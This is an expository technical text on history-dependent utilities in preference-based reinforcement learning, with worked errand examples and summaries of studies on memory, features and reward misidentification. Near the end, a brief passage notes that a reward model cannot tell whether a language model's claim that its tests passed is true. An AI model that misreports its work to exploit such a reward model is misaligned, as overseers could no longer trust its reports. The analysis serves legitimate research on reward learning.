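No per-step utility fits the errand example, because the value of the second errand depends on where the agent ran the first. A utility with a record of that location fits the example exactly, and the policy may need the record too.

### A reward for every utility

In the history-dependent reward from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, mentioned earlier, each step earns the amount by which it raises the utility. If h is the trajectory so far and h·t is the same trajectory with one more step t at the end, the reward for t is

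r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Over three steps, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(ε)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)] = u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(ε),

where ε is the empty trajectory. The intermediate utilities cancel, as potentials do in shaping, so the total reward is the utility of the complete trajectory minus a constant. A policy that maximises the expected total therefore maximises expected utility.

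The formula also needs utilities for unfinished trajectories. If the evaluator judges only complete ones, the designer can choose these utilities freely, because they cancel when the rewards are added up. Suppose a trajectory with only one errand has a utility of 0. The first errand then has a reward of 0, and the second has a reward of 1 if the agent changes places and 0 if it repeats. If that utility is 0.5 instead, the first errand has a reward of 0.5, and the second has a reward of 0.5 for a change of place and −0.5 for a repeat. Under both choices, the rewards for AB and BA total 1, and those for AA and BB total 0. The two sets of rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential that depends on the history.

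The sum has no discount. If the training algorithm discounts by γ, the designer has to divide the reward for the k-th step by γ^(k−1) to keep the total equal to the utility.

This reward can require remembering the entire history, which soon becomes impractical. With two possible choices per step, there are 1,024 histories of ten steps and over a million of twenty steps. An agent that treated each history as a separate state would rarely see the same one twice, so it would learn very slowly.

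### Compressing the history

A memory is a summary m of the past that the agent updates after each step, using only the old summary, the state and the action:

m′ = δ(m, s, a).

The memory m is sufficient if the reward for the next step depends on the past only through m and the current state s. The pair (s, m) is then a Markov state, because s, m and the action a determine the reward, the new memory and the probabilities of the next state. Standard algorithms can solve this enlarged problem, and it has an optimal policy that depends only on the current s and m.

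Two histories that end in the same state can share a memory value if every continuation adds the same amount to the utility of both. Suppose the agent runs ten errands, each to place A or place B. If the evaluator wants at least one visit to each place, four memory values are enough: no visits yet, only A, only B, and both. If the evaluator wants exactly five visits to each place, the agent can count its visits to A. But if the last five errands must repeat the first five in order, the memory has to distinguish all 32 possible openings after five errands. Each extra errand in the pattern doubles the number of openings.

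A reward machine is a compact way to write down a memory and its rewards together. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* defines it, a reward machine has a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state. After each step, a rule selects the next machine state from the current one and the latest transition. Each move between machine states has its own Markov reward function, which scores that transition. The errand example needs a machine like this:

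| Machine state | Errand at A | Errand at B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reward 0, move to "went to A" | Reward 0, move to "went to B" |
| Went to A | Reward 0, finish | Reward 1, finish |
| Went to B | Reward 1, finish | Reward 0, finish |

The paper proves that reward machines and linear temporal logic, which states goals in formulas with operators such as "always" and "eventually", can each express a task that the other can't. Some formalisms can express everything that either can, but the paper suggests that none of them is practical to optimise in general.

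### Memory in the policy

In the original errand example, only the utility needs memory. The state shows which errand is next, so a policy can go to A on the first and B on the second. More generally, if nothing happens by chance and every episode starts in the same state, the agent can follow the best trajectory as a fixed list of actions and needs to know only which step it is on.

Now suppose that chance decides where the agent runs its first errand, with equal odds. A policy that can't recall the result goes to B on the second errand with some fixed probability q. It visits both places with probability

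½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½,

so it scores 0.5 whatever q is. A policy that remembers the first destination can always go to the other place and score 1.

The reward machine in the table gives the correct utility in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from the policy. Adding memory to the policy alone doesn't solve the problem either, because every per-step utility has an optimal policy that ignores the first destination, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

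### When the utility depends on the total reward

Sometimes one number is enough memory. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that care about risk and maximise

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where H is the number of steps, each r is a Markov reward between 0 and 1, and U is strictly increasing. If U is a straight line, this is the usual objective. If U flattens as the total grows, the agent avoids risk, and if it steepens, the agent seeks risk. Although the rewards are Markov, the utility of a trajectory is history-dependent, because the value of one more unit of reward depends on the total so far.

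Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person choosing between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros, and to take the 50 if they have earned nothing. The state and the options are the same in both cases, so a policy without memory can't behave this way.

A method that Bäuerle and Rieder proposed in 2014 finds an optimal policy by adding the total reward so far, y, to the state. The agent receives nothing until the last step, when it receives U(y + r), where r is that step's original reward. This enlarged problem has a Markov reward, and its optimal policy is also optimal for the original problem. The size of the enlarged problem depends on how many different totals are possible. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10 over 100 steps, there are at most 1,001. But the number can also grow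 exponentially with the number of steps, as it does if the k-th step can earn either 0 or 1/2ᵏ.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some problems, the best policy of all has an expected utility 0.5 higher than the best policy that sees only the current state and step. An equation in the published proof has no real solution, but the construction works with different numbers. Suppose a coin flip gives the agent 1 or 0. Either way it reaches the same state, where it can take 0.5 for certain or gamble on getting 1 or 0 with equal probability. The utilities of the possible totals are:

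| Total reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

An agent that always takes the safe option ends with 0.5 or 1.5, for an average utility of 2.2. Always gambling also averages 2.2, and so does any random mixture of the two. An agent that remembers the coin flip can gamble if it won 1 and take the safe option otherwise. It averages 3.3 after a win and 2.1 after a loss, or 2.7 overall, which is 0.5 more than without memory. The size of this gap depends on the scale of the utility, which in their setup runs from 0 to the number of steps. With five steps, the gap is a tenth of the range.

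In another of their examples, the agent chooses twice between 0.5 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 1/3. Totals of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 have utilities of 0.15, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The best plan is to gamble exactly once, for an expected utility of 0.7. To follow it, the agent needs to know only which round it is in. If it can't tell the rounds apart, the best it can do is gamble with about 56% probability in each round, for an expected utility of about 0.48, compared with 0.31 for always gambling and 0.2 for never gambling. Lazzati and Metelli report lower figures because of an arithmetic error, but their conclusion holds.

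A learner that knows the rewards still has to find U, and watching an expert in one environment may not be enough. Suppose one option leads to totals of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, another leads to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, and the expert picks the first. This choice is consistent with utilities of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1.99 for the four totals, but also with 0, 0.01, 0.99 and 1.99. Now replace the second option with one that leads to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise. The new option has an expected utility of 0.597 in both cases, while the first option has 0.505 in one case and about 0.748 in the other, so the best choice depends on which utilities are correct. Watching the expert in several environments narrows down the possible utilities.

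### Learning a memory from scored trajectories

In these examples, the designer knew what the agent had to remember. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) train a network to learn what to remember. Their data are numerical scores for whole trajectories, which contain more information than comparisons because they show how much better one trajectory is than another. The task fits multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of items and the model has to infer each item's contribution. Here the group is a trajectory and the items are its steps.

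They use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a vector of numbers from step to step and updates it each time. This vector serves as the memory m. They compared four designs:

- A network without memory scores each step separately and adds up the scores.
- An LSTM reads the whole trajectory and predicts its total score from the final memory. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction when the network reads that step.
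- An LSTM computes a reward from the memory at every step, and the rewards add up to the total.
- A variant of the third design computes the reward from both the memory and the current step, so the memory doesn't have to store the current step as well.

Early and colleagues tested these designs on five tasks, using programmed rewards in place of human evaluators. In the Key task, an agent moves around a plane for 100 steps and earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state contains only the agent's position. The table shows the mean squared errors on test trajectories, averaged over ten training runs.

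| Design | Error in total score | Error in reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, total from final memory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, rewards from memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, rewards from memory and current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second design applies the formula u(h·t) − u(h) to a learned utility. It predicts total scores best, but its errors on single steps are almost as large as those of the network without memory. Training penalises only the prediction for the complete trajectory, so predictions for partial trajectories can be very inaccurate. These errors cancel in the total, but they can still adversely affect an agent that discounts, or one that learns from early rewards before it has seen many complete episodes.

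They then trained agents on the learned rewards and added the LSTM's memory to each agent's state. Other agents received the true reward without any memory and performed poorly, as in the random-errand example. Among the agents with learned rewards, those that used the fourth design did best. On two tasks, they outperformed agents that had both the true reward and the true memory. One was a version of Lunar Lander in which a spacecraft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover. Only agents that used the fourth design reliably learned to hover. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier to use, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped by acting as shaping.

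They also swapped the scores of some trajectories to imitate mistakes. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the fourth design did as badly as the network without memory on correct labels. They did not test human judgements, and they limited the memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would be enough.

### Learning a memory from comparisons

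The same networks can learn from comparisons if the Bradley–Terry loss replaces the squared error. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tried this with an LSTM and compared it with a design of their own. In their model, the utility of a segment of H steps is

U(τ) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

and the difference in utility determines the probability of each answer, as in the usual model. The reward rₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ can depend on the whole segment, including what happens later. Kim and colleagues included weights because people are especially sensitive to striking moments, such as a robot falling over.

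The network is a transformer, the kind used in large language models. It reads the states and actions in order and produces a vector for each step that can depend only on that step and earlier ones. A final layer uses each vector to compute a reward and two more vectors, a query and a key. It compares each query with all the keys to get a set of weights that sum to 1, then averages these sets over all the queries. If all the weights were equal and each reward depended only on the current step, the model would reduce to an ordinary per-step utility, apart from a constant factor.

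Kim and colleagues themselves compared the segments in 100 to 1,000 pairs for each dataset. They then used the learned rewards to train agents on existing recordings. The table shows average performance over eight runs, measured by normalised scores for the mazes and walking robots and by success rates for the robot arms. In the mazes, a four-legged robot has to find its way to a goal.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
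|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking robots | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arms | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The transformer does best on average in each group, but memory is probably not the whole explanation. The LSTM also has memory, yet it does worse than the network without memory on robot arms and in both of the larger mazes. For the walking robots, most of the transformer's advantage comes from a single dataset, where it scores 84.54 and the network without memory scores 11.56. On the other three datasets, the transformer averages about 83 and the network without memory about 79.

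The benchmarks are also a weak test of whether a method can learn history-dependent preferences, because they measure performance by a reward that doesn't depend on history. The transformer did well even when a program generated the comparisons from the benchmark's own Markov reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that it uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward. In a more direct test, they used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump, which requires the reward to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed. An agent trained on a reward without memory didn't learn the double flip.

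Kim and colleagues fit a utility that weights the rewards rₜ, but they train the agent on the unweighted rewards, which can change which trajectory is best. Suppose one trajectory has rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two rewards of 0.6 with weights of 0.5 each. The fitted utilities are 0.9 and 0.6, so the model predicts that the evaluator prefers the first. The unweighted totals are 1 and 1.2, so an agent that maximises them chooses the second. Kim and colleagues leave training with the weights to future work.

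The agents in their main experiments also choose actions from the current state alone, so in the random-errand example they would score 0.5 even with a perfect reward. The reward has limited memory too, because the network takes only the latest H steps as input. If the agent picked up a key more than H steps ago, the network has no record of it, even if the key still matters.

Language models usually avoid the first of these problems. They choose each word based on the preceding text, so their state already contains the history. A score for the whole response is then a Markov reward that arrives at the last step. The problem returns when a task runs so long that the model can no longer read the earlier text. A reward model that reads the full record can still score the episode correctly, but the language model can act well only if it has kept the details that affect the score.

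### Comparisons from an automaton

When a designer knows which events matter and in what order, the agent doesn't have to learn what to remember. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) supplies the memory as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with a fixed rule for moving between them. A labelling function lists the relevant facts about each situation, such as whether the agent has a key, and the automaton uses these facts to update its state. Unlike a reward machine, the automaton has no rewards attached. It generates comparisons, and the learner fits a reward to them.

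In the simplest version, a trajectory's score is

score(τ) = w_s · N(τ) − w_d · d(τ),

where N is the number of subgoals completed in the correct order and d is the distance from the agent's final position to the next one. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so distance matters mainly when two trajectories have completed the same number of subgoals. The trajectory with the higher score wins the comparison.

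The learned reward r̂(s, q, a) depends on the environment's state s, the automaton's state q and the action a. For each pair, the training loss is

max(0, m − [R̂(preferred) − R̂(rejected)]),

where R̂ is the discounted sum of learned rewards and m > 0 is the required gap. The policy sees s and q too, so the reward and the policy share the same memory. Alinejad and colleagues also discount when they fit the reward, which avoids the mismatch between fitting and training described earlier.

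They tested a version that fits the reward once and a version that keeps refitting it as the policy improves. Four of the six tasks take place in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to collect a key, a sword and a shield before it can defeat a dragon. The other two tasks involve a car that collects items on hilly ground and a warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The main measure was reward per training step. The refitting version eventually did best in two of the grid worlds, and both versions were competitive in the other two. On the car and warehouse tasks, both outperformed every baseline, including a reward machine and a handwritten reward.

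These results are mostly about learning speed. The comparisons also take into account the distance to the next subgoal, which the reward-machine baseline did not. That baseline gave 1 point for progress through the automaton and a small penalty per step. The results therefore don't show that learning from comparisons is better than writing down rewards with the same information.

A second scoring method rates each move in the automaton by how valuable it was to an agent trained on a simpler version of the task. Alinejad and colleagues scored 200 complete or partial trajectories in the dragon game, and the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned. They also ran a trained policy 50 times from the endpoint of each of 200 partial trajectories. The policy succeeded 94% of the time from endpoints with above-median scores and 73% of the time from the rest, so the scores reflected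 the chance of later success as well as past progress.

They also prove a theorem about when their method finds a nearly optimal policy. It applies to finite environments and makes four assumptions:

- There is a true return R\* such that whenever the automaton prefers one trajectory to another, its true return is higher by at least some δ₀ > 0.
- Some reward on the combined states (s, q) can rank the relevant trajectories in the same order as R\*.
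- With probability at least 1 − ζ, training produces a reward whose return R̂(τ) is within ε_r of R\*(τ) for most trajectories in the training distribution.
- The agent uses Q-learning with a separate table entry for each combined state and action, and it tries every one of these infinitely often.

Then, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the trained policy's expected true return is at most ε_r + ε_t below that of the best policy on the combined states. The term ε_t accounts for the remaining trajectories, where the learned return may differ more from the true return.

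The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which correct comparisons don't guarantee. The distorted utility in the earlier gamble ranked all three outcomes correctly, so its training loss would be zero if m were small enough, yet it led the agent to the wrong choice. The theorem also doesn't limit ε_t, so a policy that often produces trajectories with large errors could be far from optimal. The automaton does allow both the reward and the policy to depend on progress through the task, provided the agent can observe the facts that determine that progress.

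### When the evaluator sees more than the agent

That proviso matters because evaluators often have information that agents lack. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* extends its theorem to a designer with preferences over their own observations, which may include more than the agent sees. If those preferences satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that is Markov in the designer's observations, and the designer can send it to the agent. But the agent can receive the right reward during training without knowing what the designer saw.

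Memory helps only to the extent that the agent's observations contain the information it is missing. Suppose a colleague runs the first errand, at A or B with equal odds, and the agent has to visit the other place. If the agent never learns where the colleague went, it scores 0.5 on average, however much it remembers. If it gets one clue that is right 80% of the time, it can score 0.8. If it gets three such independent clues at different moments, it scores about 0.9 by remembering all three and going with the majority, but still 0.8 if it remembers only the latest.

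The best policy available to the agent may therefore fall short of what the evaluator could achieve. The learner should still find that policy, and whether it does can depend on whether the reward model has the same information as the evaluator. Suppose the colleague goes to A 60% of the time and to B otherwise, and the agent gets no clues about which. If the colleague went to A, the evaluator values a second errand at B at 3 and one at A at 0. If the colleague went to B, the evaluator values an errand at A at 10 and one at B at 0. On average, B is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and A is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should go to A.

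Suppose the evaluator knows where the colleague went and compares the two choices as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They pick B about 95% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second, or about 57% of the time overall. If the reward model's input omits the colleague's destination, B gets the higher score and the agent goes to the wrong place. If the input includes the destination, the reward model can learn the gaps of 3 and 10 separately. An agent trained on its scores encounters both cases in the right proportions and learns to go to A, without ever finding out where the colleague went.

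## How do features limit a nonlinear utility?

In the last example, the agent went to the wrong place because the reward model's input omitted where the colleague had gone. Every utility scores a description of the behaviour, and the numbers in that description are called features. The features limit what the utility can express, no matter how flexible the function that turns them into a score is.

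### Two places for nonlinearity

Let φ(s, a) be a vector of features for one step, such as a robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. A linear per-step utility multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

U(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

A designer can also describe the whole trajectory with a vector ψ(τ) and use the utility U(τ) = θᵀψ(τ). If ψ(τ) is the sum of the step features, the two forms agree, because

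θᵀψ(τ) = θᵀφ(s₀, a₀) + θᵀφ(s₁, a₁) + …

Trajectory features don't have to be sums of single-step features. One method that Wirth and colleagues describe sorts states into clusters and uses the share of a trajectory's states in each cluster. Adding up single-step features can't produce these shares because they depend on the trajectory's length.

A learner can give up linearity within each step or across the whole trajectory:

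- Step-level: U(τ) = g(φ(s₀, a₀)) + g(φ(s₁, a₁)) + …
- Trajectory-level: U(τ) = f(ψ(τ))

Suppose a robot should keep its distance from people. A step-level function g can make the penalty rise steeply as the distance shrinks, but two equally close passes still receive twice the penalty of one. An evaluator who judges a trip only by its closest approach would penalize both trips equally. A trajectory-level function can represent this preference if ψ includes the closest approach.

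Wirth and colleagues require the step-level form for standard reinforcement learning. Any nonlinearity then has to go inside each step's score, because standard algorithms rely on a sum over steps to estimate the remaining score from a given state without considering earlier steps. Under a trajectory-level function, the value of the next step can depend on the features accumulated so far.

A developer can still use a trajectory-level function in two ways. If the agent can update the features as it goes, they can serve as the memory described in the last section, and the reward for each step is the change in f. The developer can also search directly for policy parameters that raise the expected utility of whole trajectories. According to the survey, such methods need many trajectories and typically suit policies with fewer than a hundred parameters.

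### Counting visits

In the errand example, let ψ(τ) count the visits to A and to B.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Visits to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the counts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility if the evaluator wants one visit to each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility if the evaluator wants A, then B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The product of the counts matches the original utility exactly, but no linear function of the counts does. With weights a and b, AA scores 2a, BB scores 2b, and AB and BA each score a + b, which is the average of the other two scores. The mixed trajectories therefore can't score higher than both AA and BB.

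Applying a nonlinear g at each step doesn't help either. If φ records only the place, g takes one value for A and another for B, so the totals are the same as with two weights. If φ also records the errand, the result is the original per-step utility with four scores, which also can't put AB and BA above the other two.

With the product, a designer also can't evaluate a policy from its average features alone. Those averages are enough for a linear utility, since E[θᵀψ(τ)] = θᵀE[ψ(τ)]. A policy that always produces AB and one that produces AA or BB with equal probability both average one visit to each place, so every linear utility of the counts ranks them equally. But the evaluator values the first policy at 1 and the second at 0.

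Whether a utility counts as linear depends on the features. If the designer adds the product to ψ as a third feature, a linear utility can put all its weight on it. The designer, rather than the learner, then has to supply the product, either by thinking of it in advance or by including many candidates. With 15 features, adding every product of two different ones brings the total to 120.

The extra features can make learning slower. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, review an algorithm for utilities that are linear in d trajectory features. If the transition probabilities are known, its total regret over N rounds is at most of order

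Q · d · log(N/δ) · √N

with probability at least 1 − δ, where Q is a constant that comes from a bound on the weights. Ignoring the logarithm, the average regret per round is proportional to d/√N. Going from 15 features to 120 therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee by 64, if Q doesn't change. The result allows the true reward to be history-dependent, provided the trajectory features capture the relevant history.

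### Trajectories with equal features

A function of ψ can represent a utility U exactly when any two trajectories with equal features also have equal utility.

The condition is necessary because if U(τ) = f(ψ(τ)) and ψ(τ₁) = ψ(τ₂), then U(τ₁) = U(τ₂). It is also sufficient because, for each feature vector x that some trajectory has, we can define f(x) as the utility shared by all trajectories with those features.

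Suppose the evaluator now wants a visit to A followed by a visit to B, as in the last row of the table. AB is worth 1 and BA is worth 0, but both have the counts (1, 1), so every function of the counts gives them the same score. That score is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two.

More data doesn't help. If the evaluator compares all pairs equally often and answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the best-fitting function of the counts scores AB and BA 0.47 above AA and BB. An agent trained on it visits both places but scores no higher for starting with A. A larger network that takes the same counts as input would also score AB and BA equally.

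Better features solve the problem even with a linear utility. If φ records both the errand and the place, a linear utility can reproduce the earlier per-step scores that make only AB optimal. Those scores rank BA below AA and BB, although the evaluator now values all three at 0.

An exact match is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the right policy. If nothing happens by chance and every episode starts in the same state, some function f of ψ is maximized only by truly optimal policies exactly when there is a feature vector that only optimal trajectories have. Given such a vector, f can assign it 1 and every other vector 0. Without one, every feature vector belongs to some suboptimal trajectory, so for any f, a suboptimal trajectory shares the top score.

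For example, suppose the evaluator most wants both errands done at A, and otherwise prefers AB to BA. AB and BA have the same counts, but only AA has the counts (2, 0), so the counts are enough to find the best trajectory. If A then limits each customer to one visit, AA becomes impossible, and the counts are no longer enough to find the best remaining trajectory.

When outcomes are random, features can sometimes omit something that matters to the evaluator and still give the correct average utility. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 on a dry day and 6 on a wet one, and half of all days are wet. A utility that ignores the weather and gives every delivery 8 has the correct average, as long as the agent's choices don't affect which days it delivers on. An agent that checked the forecast could wait for dry days, and this utility would then undervalue its deliveries. The learner also may not arrive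 at the average of 8 from comparisons, as in the example of the colleague's errand.

### Features for the policy

The policy also has features, which can differ from those of the utility. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider an agent that sees only a summary of the history. If the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, this agent can do as well as one that sees the full history exactly when the histories in each group with the same length and summary all have an optimal action in common.

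In the random-errand example, a summary that shows only which errand is next fails this condition, because the best second errand depends on the first. Visit counts satisfy the condition because the two histories have different counts.

Checking this condition requires knowing the optimal actions, so the paper also gives stricter conditions that are easier to verify and together guarantee that a policy based on the summary can be optimal. The evaluator's preferences must depend only on how often, on average, each combination of summary and action occurs, and must be complete, transitive and consistent over these frequencies. Equally long histories with the same summary must also have the same probabilities for the next observation, and must lead to the same next summary after the same action and observation.

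The errand preferences fail the requirement about frequencies if the summary shows only which errand is next. An even mixture of AB and BA uses each place for each errand half the time, and so does an even mixture of AA and BB, but the evaluator values the first mixture at 1 and the second at 0.

### Choosing a model

The methods in the 2017 survey differ mainly in what the designer has to know about the features. A linear utility requires the most knowledge, because the designer must choose features whose weighted sum captures what the evaluator wants. Wirth and colleagues describe a chess program with 15 predefined features. Its developers derived comparisons of positions from annotated databases of professional games, where symbols mark a small or a decisive advantage. The best results came close to a strong handwritten utility but required 2.12 million comparisons.

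Having few features therefore doesn't guarantee that a few comparisons will be enough. Chess is hard, and the annotations were noisy. By contrast, typical methods needed 5 to 40 comparisons to find an optimal policy in simple test problems such as balancing a pole, where a program usually made the comparisons using the true return.

Predefined features worked well for simulated robot arms in 35 household tasks, such as carrying a glass of water past a laptop. In each round, the user picked the best of five trajectories. After 20 rounds, the learned rankings scored between 0.78 and 0.93 out of a possible 1, depending on the type of task.

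Decision trees let the utility change at thresholds. A tree might give one score to trips on which a robot came within half a metre of someone and a higher score to the rest. In the survey's example, the learner first converts the comparisons into a ranking. If it treats the ranks as numbers, neighbouring trajectories are always equally far apart, so the middle outcome in the earlier gamble is again halfway between the other two. If it treats the ranks as separate categories, it loses the distances between them.

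Kernel methods assume that behaviours with similar features have similar utilities. With a Gaussian kernel, the utility of a feature vector x is

U(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …, where k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are examples the learner has already seen, and the learner fits the coefficients to the comparisons. The kernel is close to 1 for similar vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, so a new behaviour gets its score mainly from nearby examples. The parameter ℓ sets how quickly the kernel falls with distance. In the errand example, a kernel on the visit counts can reproduce the product because it can score each of the three count vectors separately. A kernel on single steps can't reproduce it, because its scores are still added up over the trajectory.

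A Gaussian process uses a kernel in a similar way but also estimates the uncertainty of each score. In one experiment, a robot learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The Gaussian process scored the parameters of the robot's policy directly, so the learner could compare new policies without running the robot. Wirth and colleagues doubt that this would work for policies with many parameters, because it would need too many samples. Kernel methods also require a lot of computation.

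Neural networks require the least knowledge about features because they can construct their own. In a typical network, the earlier layers compute a vector h(s, a) and the last layer applies weights to it, so U(s, a) = wᵀh(s, a). The utility is linear in features that the network has learned from comparisons. But the network can't recover information missing from its input, and if it scores each step separately, a trajectory's utility is still the sum of its step scores.

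This flexibility requires more comparisons. The survey reports that Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred for Atari games and simulated robots. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe later attempts to learn more from each answer. One method crops the compared clips and assumes that the preference stays the same. It also uses the model's own labels for new pairs when the model's confidence is high. On a benchmark with simulated evaluators, two leading network-based methods did well only when the evaluators made no mistakes.

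### Features that happen to correlate

A network that learns its own features can learn the wrong ones. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch. A program compared trajectories using a known true reward. The researchers generated both good and bad trajectories by replacing between 0% and 100% of a well-trained policy's actions with random ones. The largest dataset for each task contained comparisons of all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 trajectories.

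The reward model's input included enough information to work out the true reward. One policy was trained on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and the results were averaged over three runs.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
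| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy than for the better one, so the problem was in the reward model rather than in policy training. In the reaching task, the learned reward averaged 45.0 for the worse policy and 3.4 for the better one.

In the feeding task, the reward model learned to reward movement in one direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Let y be the spoon's position along a line through the person's mouth, with y = 0 at the mouth and negative values in front of it. A good utility penalises distance from the mouth, so it increases with −|y|. In most training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, where −|y| and y are equal. The learned reward increased with y, so it rewarded the robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

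In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the arm spun far faster than it had in that data. Removing the joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. Removing inputs didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had used it in the wrong way.

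The equal-features limit doesn't explain these failures, since the inputs were sufficient to compute the right utility. Several functions of those inputs predicted nearly all the answers, and training produced one that was wrong outside the data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% for feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% for reaching and from 0% to 1.3% for scratching.

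A hand-chosen feature can help even if it adds no new information. In Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task, the robot's tool must touch the right area, move far enough since the last contact and not press too hard. The input contained everything needed to check this, but the model still failed with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when they added a feature that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

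In the feeding task, the learned utility needed information about the food, even though the policy could succeed without it. A policy trained on the true reward without this information succeeded 99.0% of the time, because it could learn movements that kept food on the spoon. When the reward model lacked the information, the success rate was only 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had it. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

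The main limitations of these experiments are that a program supplied the comparisons and that the datasets were complete before policy training began, so the evaluator could not compare spinning with reaching. The problem also seems to depend on the task. For a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward no longer clearly favoured the worse policy with a larger dataset.

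Reward models for language models can fail in the same two ways. If the answers evaluators prefer also tend to be longer, a model can predict their choices from length. And if a transcript contains a claim that a program passed its tests but omits the results, a reward model given only the transcript must assign the same score whether or not the claim is true.

### Asking for reasons

An evaluator who explains their choices can help separate correlated features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a large box. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue, a utility based on colour fits every comparison as well as one based on size. More comparisons of the same kind can't separate the two utilities, but an evaluator can by giving the reason "because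 it is larger".

Their method trains a network to turn each trajectory into a vector e(τ). A language model that stays fixed turns the task description into a vector t and the reason into a vector c. The utility is the product e(τ)ᵀt. For each comparison, the method splits e(τ) into a part that points along c and a remainder at right angles to it:

e(τ) = (e(τ)ᵀc / ‖c‖²) c + remainder.

The utility then splits into a score from each part. Training pushes the part along c to predict the evaluator's choice by itself. One version also pushes the remainder to give both trajectories the same score, so that it can't explain the preference. A looser version only encourages the part along c to account for more of the difference. In both versions, a penalty prevents that part from making up the whole utility.

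Hwang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which a robot must pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the right trajectory. The table gives the results for the pick-up task with the strict version of the method.

| Input | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
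|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state | 54.0% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Camera images | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |

An accuracy of 16.7% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had learned to follow the colour. Reasons helped much more with images than with numerical states, where the strict version did slightly worse at pulling (86.0%) than the same model without reasons (90.7%).

The reason alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The language model supplies a direction for "larger", but the network still has to learn which trajectories to place along it. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could place redness along that direction and still satisfy the whole training objective. Tasks with opposite colours make this harder, because they share the reason but not the colour. Even without reasons, training on all four tasks raised the accuracy with images from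 16.7% to 53.3%.

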